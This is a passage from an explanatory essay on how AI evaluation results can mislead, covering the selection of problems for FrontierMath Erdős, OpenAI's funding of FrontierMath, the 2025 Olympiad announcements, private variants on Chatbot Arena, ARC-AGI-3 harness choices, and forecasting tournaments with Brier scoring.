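| One attempt, up to $300 (the official rule) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| One attempt, up to $500 | 3 of 68 | 4% |
| Any number of attempts at any cost | 5 of 68 | 7% |

These alternatives are approximate, because the model could see a running balance and might have worked differently under another limit. Still, all four rules are reasonable, and a sceptic choosing among them after the run would report that the model solved nothing, while its maker would report 7%. The $300 limit makes the result believable only because Epoch chose it before anyone knew what a solution would cost.

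The cost per solved problem also depends on which attempts are counted. The official run cost about $10,000 per problem solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved. Both figures are useful for budgeting.

Pooling results has a similar effect on Epoch's original FrontierMath, a set of problems with known answers. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, a researcher ran one version of GPT-5 on the test 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. Counting every problem that any model had solved on any run gave 57%, a score that no single model had achieved.

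The way Epoch counts problems also affects scores. Its 68 items come from only 65 problems, because Epoch split two of them into parts. One of the two is the question of how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is almost certainly 5, 6 or 7, and Epoch lists each possibility as a separate item. A proof that the answer is 5 would also rule out 6 and 7, so that one proof could earn three points, more than GPT-6 Astra's official score.

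By 29 October, 17 of the 68 items had solutions from any source, human or AI, according to Epoch AI's web page for the test. OpenAI's release of 6 October accounts for many of them. The resulting 25% pools everyone's efforts, at unknown cost, so it isn't the success rate of any one system. But Epoch had published this list of difficult problems five weeks before OpenAI's release, and OpenAI played no part in choosing them. Anyone can now count how many of the 68 OpenAI solved, which gives a minimum for its success rate on the list.

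### How a chooser tilts a list

Bloom calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and says it favours topics he likes. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. One new idea might solve all seven and raise a model's score by 10 percentage points. Adamczewski and Bloom think this very unlikely, but the possibility means that the 68 problems are not fully independent.

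The Millennium list also reflects the interests of the people who chose it. Wiles wrote the official description of a problem in his own field, number theory, and Jaffe and Witten wrote one in theirs, mathematical physics. Having a board select the problems doesn't remove the influence of taste. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Litt says of some problems the board accepted, "Some I frankly do not care for."

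Choosers also favour problems with a reputation. This is useful because a problem that many people have failed to solve is unlikely to have an easy answer. But a famous problem comes with decades of partial results that a model can combine, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows, while a mathematician's own next problem may have no literature. Success on famous problems could therefore overstate how much a model will help with a new problem, or understate it if the new problem is easy and nobody has looked at it.

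The reputations of the people choosing the problems may also matter. When more than one tier seemed to fit a problem, Epoch chose the lower one, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it. This is prudent, but some solutions will deserve more credit than the problem's tier suggests.

The preference for checkable answers is probably the strongest bias. Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could have qualified for the Open Problems test but a proof could not, because a computer can check a counterexample. So the most celebrated AI result of 2026 would have scored nothing. Romik also predicted that AI breakthroughs would, for at least a year, mostly be counterexamples and rare objects. But Alpöge announced a proof within months, and results on a list of only constructions would not have indicated that one was coming.

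Requiring a proof in Lean allows more kinds of mathematics but creates a different bias, toward problems in areas that Lean's library covers well, whatever their mathematical difficulty. A model can find a correct argument and still fail because the argument relies on theorems that nobody has yet translated into Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's unit-distance disproof, which took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

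Choosers sometimes drop the problems that current models can solve, as First Proof's contributors did in June. This keeps a test difficult but introduces another bias, against the models used for screening. Suppose two equally good models can each solve 50 of 100 candidate problems, 35 of them in common. A chooser tries the first model and discards everything it solves, which leaves 50 problems. The first model scores 0% on these, while the second solves 15 and scores 30%. If the second model came out a year later, readers would mistake the difference for impressive progress.

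FrontierMath Erdős will run into the same difficulty. Once Epoch tests a model whose training data extends past October, it will have to exclude at least 17 items to avoid contamination. GPT-6 Astra's official score will then fall from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51, because both its solutions are among the items removed. A new model that solves two of the 51 will look better than GPT-6 Astra, even if the two are equally good. Epoch could reduce the confusion by always printing the old model's score on the full list next to its score on the shortened one.

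Developers can also aim their training at a public list. This is close to cheating when the list consists of test questions with known answers, but it may be good research when the problems are open. A company that spends months teaching its model about Sidon sets could well produce good theorems, but a mathematician in another field would then learn very little from the model's success rate.

### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

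Whoever owns the list can do more than target its problems. The original FrontierMath has 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 harder ones in a fourth. Our World in Data notes that only 12 of them are public. Epoch keeps the rest secret so that the answers don't leak into training data. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, far above any earlier model. On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

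Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open, and said the contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch was holding back some problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

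Critics said the contributors should have known whom they were working for, since some might have refused. They also objected that the public was being asked to trust a score OpenAI had given itself on a test whose answers it held and its competitors did not. This second objection does not depend on accusing OpenAI of cheating, because a company can benefit from seeing the problems without training on them, for example by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best.

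The next set of scores made people more suspicious. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, had solved 32% of the problems on the first attempt with a programming tool. Epoch tested the same model and got 11%. A mathematician who had written problems for the test, commenting on the early 2025 essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, called the threefold difference "Not Great" and thought OpenAI was probably improving its models against FrontierMath, at least indirectly. The mathematician could find no published results for the problems that Epoch had held back.

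Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or a different subset of the problems, though it said it lacked full insight into the company's methods. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician at the time, replied to the essay that OpenAI's version had reasoned for far longer than the public one could. That difference in computation is an innocent explanation that could plausibly account for the whole gap.

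The essay's author had a different doubt, about what the score meant. FrontierMath's answers are numbers or similar objects that a computer can compare, and the author, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, suspected that many of the problems needed less creativity than a proof. When given a puzzle about a grasshopper from a Hungarian school competition, o3-mini failed every time, although five pupils in the eighth and ninth grades had solved it. The author used the ordinary chat version, which had less time to reason, and models have improved greatly since then. But the example shows why a score on problems with computable answers may not predict performance on proofs.

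The problems that Epoch held back offered the best way to test the suspicion. A model that had learned the answers to the other problems should have done noticeably worse on problems its makers hadn't seen. Fifty such problems would have been enough to detect a large advantage, but not a small one. A model with a true success rate of 32% would solve nine or fewer of 50 only about 2% of the time, so a score that low would have been strong evidence of a leak.

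Later results suggest that paying for the test gave OpenAI no lasting lead. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. These results don't show how OpenAI got its 2024 and 2025 scores. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but the arrangement was flawed either way because outsiders couldn't check.

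Epoch has changed the arrangement for the Open Problems test. It owns the test outright, and a grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot. It sells access to the checking programs on the same terms to any buyer, though OpenAI was still the only buyer by July 2026. Buyers can try as often as they like and learn immediately when an answer is right. Under the pilot terms Epoch described, they must report any success, but Epoch mentions no duty to report failures. Selling access could therefore recreate the reporting bias the test was supposed to reduce.

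### What a fairer choice would cost

Epoch's stated ideal is "a random sample of all unsolved math problems". Nobody has a catalogue of them all, but a tester can declare a smaller pool, such as the 652 open problems on Bloom's website, and use a future lottery result to choose problems from it. The success rate on those problems would then be an estimate for the whole pool, with a margin of error anyone can calculate. If a system could solve 65 of the 652, a random draw of 68 would include about seven of those, and usually between three and eleven.

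The main drawback of a random list is that it contains many problems that few people care about. A tester could sort the pool into tiers and draw equally from each, although this brings back some of the choosers' judgement. A random draw also gives less protection against rehearsal than it seems to, because at $300 per problem a company could try all 652 in private for about $196,000, which is less than Epoch spent on its 68. The pool also reflects somebody's choice, in this case the problems that interested Paul Erdős.

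Rival panels would show how much the choosers' taste affects the score. People who expect AI to do well could pick half the problems and sceptics the other half, and the tester would publish the two scores separately. If the scores were about the same, readers could stop worrying about who had chosen the list. The sceptics might pick hopeless problems, so each panel should have to state beforehand which results would change its mind. Using two panels would require twice as many experts, and each half would need to be large. With 34 problems in each half and a true success rate of 10% on both, a gap of four solved problems could easily be luck.

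Rotating the choosers is cheaper. Bloom currently picks the Erdős problems, runs the website they come from and sits on the three-person board for Open Problems. Few people know the problems better, and Adamczewski and Bloom are frank about the biases, but one mathematician's preferences affect two prominent tests. A new chooser each year would prevent that, but would make scores from different years hard to compare. Running one old model on every new list would make comparison easier, and would cost roughly $20,000 each time at the prices of the Erdős test.

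A sealed reserve, which the tester publishes only as a hash, keeps developers from tailoring their systems to it, but secrecy also hides mistakes. When Epoch revised the original FrontierMath in 2026, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, about four in ten of the 350, according to Digital Applied (2026). Scores rose across the board, which suggests that some correct answers had been marked wrong. Part of the ceiling that Epoch saw in GPT-5's results may have been due to such errors. More readers would probably have found them sooner, although one of the few public examples contained a faulty formula for four months before anyone told its author.

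Another weakness of a sealed list of open problems is that other people may solve them while the list is secret. Testing a company's model on the list also means sending the problems to that company's computers, so each test makes the list less secret unless the company agrees not to keep the text.

The cheapest way to improve FrontierMath Erdős would probably be to add a comparison group. Epoch could draw 68 problems at random from the nearly 600 that Bloom passed over, leave out any that people have since solved, and run the same models on them under the same limits. That would cost roughly another $20,000 per model, plus the work of stating the problems in Lean. If GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them, readers would know that its 3% score is largely due to Bloom's demanding selection. If it solved two, the choice of problems would matter less than critics of hand-picked lists suppose.

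## Whether outsiders can see the attempts that failed

Outsiders can't tell from a fair list of problems what a company did with it in private. The company may have entered the best of a dozen models, repeated the test until it did well, or withheld its score. Sceptics of registered challenges doubt that a public list can do anything about such hidden attempts.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

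The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students solve six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. AI companies had no say in the problems for the July 2025 contest in Australia. Within days, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

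| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | An experimental reasoning model |
| Preparation | Extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions, and general hints about IMO problems | General-purpose training, according to the company |
| Graders | The IMO's own coordinators | Three former medallists, who had to agree on each score |
| Announcement | Monday 21 July, with the IMO's permission | Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony |

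Everyone knew there were six problems, so neither company could hide its failure on the last one. But each chose which model to enter and whether to announce the score. Companies didn't have to declare beforehand that they were taking part, so outsiders can't tell how many tried, did badly and stayed silent.

OpenAI also chose its own graders. This matters less because the company published the proofs for anyone to check, though some readers found their clipped style hard to follow. The IMO's coordinators graded Google's solutions, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points and praised the solutions' clarity. But the coordinators had not watched the models produce the answers. The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, quotes Dolinar's warning that the IMO "cannot validate the methods",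 including how much computation the companies used and whether people helped.

The companies disagreed about when they could announce their results. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the IMO's board had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their recognition. Mikhail Samin, who criticised OpenAI's conduct, reported that the companies cooperating with the IMO, which did not include OpenAI, had agreed on 16 July to wait until the 28th. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which it did. Both accounts can be true. Brown added that OpenAI had earlier declined to enter a version of the contest in Lean and had never been invited to enter one in ordinary language. OpenAI stayed outside the official arrangement and so announced its result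 first, before anyone independent had graded it.

Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, responded by listing ways a team leader could make ordinary students look brilliant. The leader could give them days instead of hours, rewrite the problems in a friendlier form, allow textbooks and software, let all six students work together, steer them towards promising approaches, or submit only the best of their six solutions. If they solved nothing, the leader could withdraw the team without telling anyone. Tao said a fair comparison required a controlled method that the competing teams had not chosen. He declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition.

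Submitting only the best of several solutions can greatly raise a score. A model with a 60% chance of solving each of five problems in one try will solve all five only about 8% of the time. If it makes four independent tries at each problem and submits a correct answer whenever it has one, the chance rises to about 88%. This is fair if the model selects the answers itself, since a customer could pay for the same extra computation, but a customer without mathematicians won't get the same results if the company's mathematicians made the selection.

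These doubts barely weaken the existence claim, since most teenagers would still score close to zero with every advantage on Tao's list. The doubts matter more when people compare the two companies, or compare either with public models. Scientific American mentions a parallel test by MathArena in which none of five public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, produced a completely correct solution. The private models were evidently much stronger, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gap came from extra computation.

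Each company could have registered its model, number of runs and graders the day before the exam. That would have met Tao's demand for advance disclosure and exposed any company that withdrew silently. But registration would not have shown whether a company made more runs than it had registered.

### The best of 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena takes its prompts from users rather than from a fixed set of problems. Users type whatever they like, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess organisations do with wins and losses.

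*The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that the site let a few favoured companies test many unreleased models at once and withhold scores they disliked. They counted 27 variants from Meta in a single month. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also tested extensively in private.

After about 1,200 votes against evenly matched rivals, the random error in a model's rating is typically about 10 points. The table shows how far, on average, an error of that size raises the highest-rated of several equally good variants above its true rating.

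| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | Win rate the excess implies against an equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 3 | 8 points | 51% |
| 10 | 15 points | 52% |
| 27 | 20 points | 53% |

The excess shrinks with more votes. With 100 times as many votes for each variant, the best of 27 would be only about 2 points too high. Actual variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If the true ratings vary by about as much as the random error, the best of 27 will appear 28 points better than the average variant but will really be about 14 points better, so a company that publishes the winner's rating will overstate the improvement.

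Private testing also gives a company data about what voters like. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

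Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model to too few users. That gives them an interest in the outcome, but they disclosed this interest, along with the private variants that Cohere submitted for the study.

The site's operators disputed the findings, replying that every developer could submit more models, so a company that tested fewer had not been treated unfairly, and that it makes little sense to publish scores for models nobody can use. Equal access might be fair to the companies, but readers would then see inflated scores from all of them. The operators could also have published the number of private variants without naming any unreleased models. The researchers wanted them to publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. By the arithmetic above,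 a limit of three reduces the excess from 20 points to 8, and publishing all the scores lets readers correct for the rest.

### One model, 70.3% and 100%

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, keeps much more control over its tests. Under its policy, it runs the models itself on unpublished tasks and reports a single run instead of the best of several. It requires companies to agree not to retain the tasks, and tells them not to expect repeated rounds of feedback to improve a model. Sponsors, who include five AI companies, can't delay or suppress a result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports record scores only on hidden tasks, to reduce the risk that developers have tuned their systems to the test.

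When outsiders submit their own systems, ARC Prize compares each system's scores on public and hidden tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points. A system that does very well on the public games but badly on the hidden ones has probably been tuned to the public games.

However, the policy's 30-day deadline for publishing an unreleased model's score starts only when the company releases the model. If a company tested three versions and released one, the deadline would never start for the other two. ARC Prize discourages such testing, but a public count of tested versions would be a better guarantee. ARC Prize also doesn't always follow its written rules. The policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra that ARC Prize listed in September cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

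*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another. A score of 100% means the model completed every level of every game in no more moves than the human baseline. Both scores are true because ARC Prize tested the model under two sets of working conditions.

With the standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal connection to the game. The model can write notes to itself, but the harness discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness, called a provider adapter, uses features the model's developer sells to customers. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when that grows too long. Readers can use the lower score to compare the model with rivals under identical conditions, while the higher one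 is closer to what a customer could get from it.

The choice of harness even decides who wins.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had argued for the adapter in July, when its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with the standard harness. OpenAI reported that Sol, once it could keep its reasoning, solved all six levels of a game where no leading model had got past the first. It also reported a score of 38.3% across the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI said Sol's score had tripled, which fits its earlier 13.3% on the public games rather than its 7.8% on the hidden ones. The 38.3% is therefore probably a score on public games, and comparing it with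 a rival's score on hidden games is unsound.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded with a sensible rule that developers may use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the test. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

Many reports omitted the settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9% in September, and news outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake, and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. The mistake is still easy to make because the ARC-AGI-3 column of ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, which was released less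 than two months later.

The headline score of 99.9% was the best of several, even among runs with the same harness. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so picking the best made little difference. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. TNW reports that an embargoed draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. That matches the run at maximum effort, while the 99.9% came from a lower setting. ARC Prize published all 12 runs, so anyone can see which scores OpenAI could choose from.

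Zeng, Wang and colleagues were more open about selecting their score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness first played the public games with one Claude model. It then used a second to replay every game on which the first had scored below 80, and kept the higher score. They stated this rule plainly, so they weren't cherry-picking. But because the 99% combines the better results from two models, it is little guide to how often either would succeed alone.

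### Old models in new papers

Selection can also make AI look weaker than it is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models, mainly in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150, to measure how far the tested models were behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

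The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about four points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points. The lag seems real, but its size is much less certain.

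Testing an old model does no harm if readers know which model it was, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone who reads that AI fails at clinical diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested one small model with its reasoning switched off. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, changing that setting alone could raise GPT-6 Astra's score from 35.2% to 62.7%.

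This can mislead even if nobody has hidden a failed attempt. Peer review takes months, the newest models can be expensive, and researchers may have no access to them. Gringras and Salahshoor don't accuse anyone of bad faith. They did not confirm their hypothesis that the pattern differs between papers with favourable and unfavourable conclusions. They also didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions a newer model would overturn.

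Registration could even make the lag worse. A researcher who registers an exact model in January and runs the test in November will be testing an old one. Registering a rule for choosing the model, such as "the highest-ranked public model on the day of the test", would avoid this without letting the researcher pick whichever model gives the result they want. The abstract should then name the model, the settings and the date.

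### Which safeguards catch which attempts

Companies try many versions of a model before releasing one, and no registry could or should stop them. These trials distort a test score only if they reveal something about the test. Suppose a company tries 27 equally good variants on its own problems and enters the one that scores best. Luck inflates that variant's private score, but the luck doesn't carry over to new problems, so the official score will be a fair estimate of the variant's ability. Outsiders therefore don't need to know about the other 26 variants if the official problems are new and the company enters only one variant.

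| Safeguard | Hidden attempts it catches | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser runs the test | Extra official runs, human help, failures left out of the results | Earlier attempts on the same problems, if the company has seen them |
| One submission per developer | The best of many variants on the official test | Variants entered through partners or under other names |
| Sealed problems, used once | Rehearsal, and tuning to the test | A decision not to enter after poor private results |
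| Logged access | Repeated queries to a hidden test, including unreleased models | Anything run on the company's own computers with its own copy of the problems |
| Audit of internal runs | Unreported attempts at public or open problems | Runs that the company kept out of the records it showed the auditor |

First Proof and ARC Prize both run the systems themselves. Doing the same at the Olympiad would have answered most of Tao's questions about it. But running the systems costs money, and companies must let the organiser use the model. When the model runs on the company's computers, the organiser also has to trust the company not to substitute another model or let staff intervene.

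Limiting each developer to one submission is easy and would have prevented the inflation on Chatbot Arena, but a single run can be unlucky. An organiser who wants a better estimate can run the same submission five times and publish the average. Unlike the maximum, the average doesn't rise simply because there were more runs.

Sealed problems become less useful with repeated use. ARC Prize calls its main test set "semi-private" because some tasks may leak over time, and it plans to replace each version of the test after roughly a year. By then, a company that has entered several models may have learned something about the hidden tasks from the scores, even if it never stored any of them.

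Logs help only if outsiders can see them. Chatbot Arena's operators must have known how many models Meta was testing, since they ran the comparisons, but the public learned the number from independent researchers. Publishing the number of entries is enough to show readers how many attempts a winning result was chosen from. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's two public competitions in 2026 drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams. With that many entries, the winning score of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 should not be taken as typical.

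A company can still try published open problems in private, where no organiser will see a query. An auditor inside the company could search its records for the text of the registered problems, and compare the computing time in those records with the computing time the company paid for. The auditor could read just a random 10% of the records, and if 20 unreported attempts were scattered through them, the sample would include at least one about 88% of the time. Companies will object that the records contain trade secrets, but accountants and safety inspectors already work under confidentiality agreements, and the auditor would only have to publish the number of attempts.

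## Registering predictions in forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people outside the company being tested state in advance how likely they think each result is. Their forecasts record how surprising a result was, while an audit can show only how many attempts lie behind it. Without that record, when a system solves a famous problem, enthusiasts tend to say they saw it coming, and sceptics tend to say the problem was easier than it looked. Registering the problem does not prevent this, because it binds only the company taking the test.

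The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that Tetlock was struck that respected analysts disagreed so fundamentally about the cold war and what would happen next. They couldn't all be right, but nobody could score their forecasts as long as they wrote "may" and "likely" instead of giving numbers.

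### How the scoring works

Each tournament question has a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer, called a resolution rule. Forecasters submit probabilities, which they can usually revise, and the organiser records each one with its date. Once the answer is known, the organiser scores the probabilities.

The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over all the questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

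| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85 | 0.08² = 0.006 |
| 16% | (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71 | 0.16² = 0.026 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports f. The score the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

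The forecaster's report does not affect the last part, and the first part is smallest when f equals p. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 30%, 0.25 from reporting 50%, and 0.30 from reporting 0%. Without the squaring, the same person would expect 0.42 from reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting 0%, so exaggerating would improve the expected score.

This holds only for forecasters who want a good average score. If only the winner among hundreds gets a prize, a forecaster may do better to exaggerate and hope for luck.

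A single outcome can't prove a probability wrong, since about one in twelve events with an 8% chance will happen. Testers therefore check whether forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they call 8% likely happen about 8% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some highly consequential areas.

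### The intelligence agencies' tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament on several hundred questions about world events. Research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them, and combined their forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

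The project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. Picking the top 2% of thousands of people is much like picking the best of 27 chatbots, because some of the top scorers will have been lucky. But the project tested the superforecasters on new questions the following year, and Tetlock and Gardner report that about 70% stayed in the top group, compared with the roughly 2% expected from luck alone.

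### An eight per cent chance of gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who have long disagreed about how suddenly AI will advance, recorded forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

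Christiano also wrote down what a gold medal would change, with a clarity that is rare in arguments about AI. It would raise Christiano's estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. A silver or bronze would change neither estimate.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold threshold in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85. The scores are close, and both are high because both forecasters had thought the result unlikely. Christiano had valued a win for Yudkowsky at "1 bit of epistemic credit", because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the probabilities they had given that outcome, 92% and 84%, would have favoured Christiano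 by only about 1.1 to 1. After a commenter objected, Christiano agreed that updating less would be reasonable, since neither forecaster had thought very hard about the question.

The second forecast shows why a written rule matters. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests. The rule counted Problem 6 as the hardest, unless Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it counted Problem 3. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which only five students solved. But Problem 6 was algebra that year and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so Problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof didn't solve it. AlphaProof also took up to three days on some of its solutions. Without the rule, the two sides could have argued indefinitely about whether the AI had done what the forecast described.

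In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI writing a maths paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded. Because the bet was public, it would have been embarrassing for Litt to keep quiet or find fault with each new result.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

Bets between two people are mostly anecdotes, so larger panels are a better guide to what informed people expected. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. The table shows the probability each group gave to the eventual outcome of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

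| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four questions were independent, the experts' forecasts would fit these results about 65 times better than the superforecasters'. But the questions are related, because someone who expected AI to improve slowly would do badly on all four. Four poor forecasts therefore count as little more than one mistake about the pace of progress.

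Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green technology, and individuals in neither group did better than simply predicting no change. So the tournament is decent evidence that its superforecasters underestimated AI, but not that they were poor forecasters generally. There was also no clear link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so a correct forecast about an Olympiad medal is little reason to trust the same person's forecast about human extinction.

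A different group did much better on mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, whose median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. Most had come to the survey through the organisers' newsletter and social media posts, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These enthusiasts were accurate on FrontierMath but overestimated the best score on a programming test, forecasting 88% when the actual score was 80.9%.

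The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has questioned over 330 experts and about 60 superforecasters since 2025. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined that August, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score had reached 94% by September. The panel had more credentials and forecast later than many of the people in the survey, yet its forecasts were much further off.

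### Forecasts of the 2026 results

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave 20.4% by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. The experts' median for 2040 was 60% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed.

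Other forecasters had also expected a longer wait. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, were closer in July 2025, when the market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a bigger surprise. In November 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a median solution date of December 2059 alongside the question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Only 21 people had contributed to the group of forecasts that included this date. A separate Metaculus question pointed to 2035 just days before the proof, as Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, and Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

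These dates exaggerate the surprise somewhat. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the site's real-time estimate would have been earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026. An organiser who wants to measure surprise should ask for new forecasts shortly before the test.

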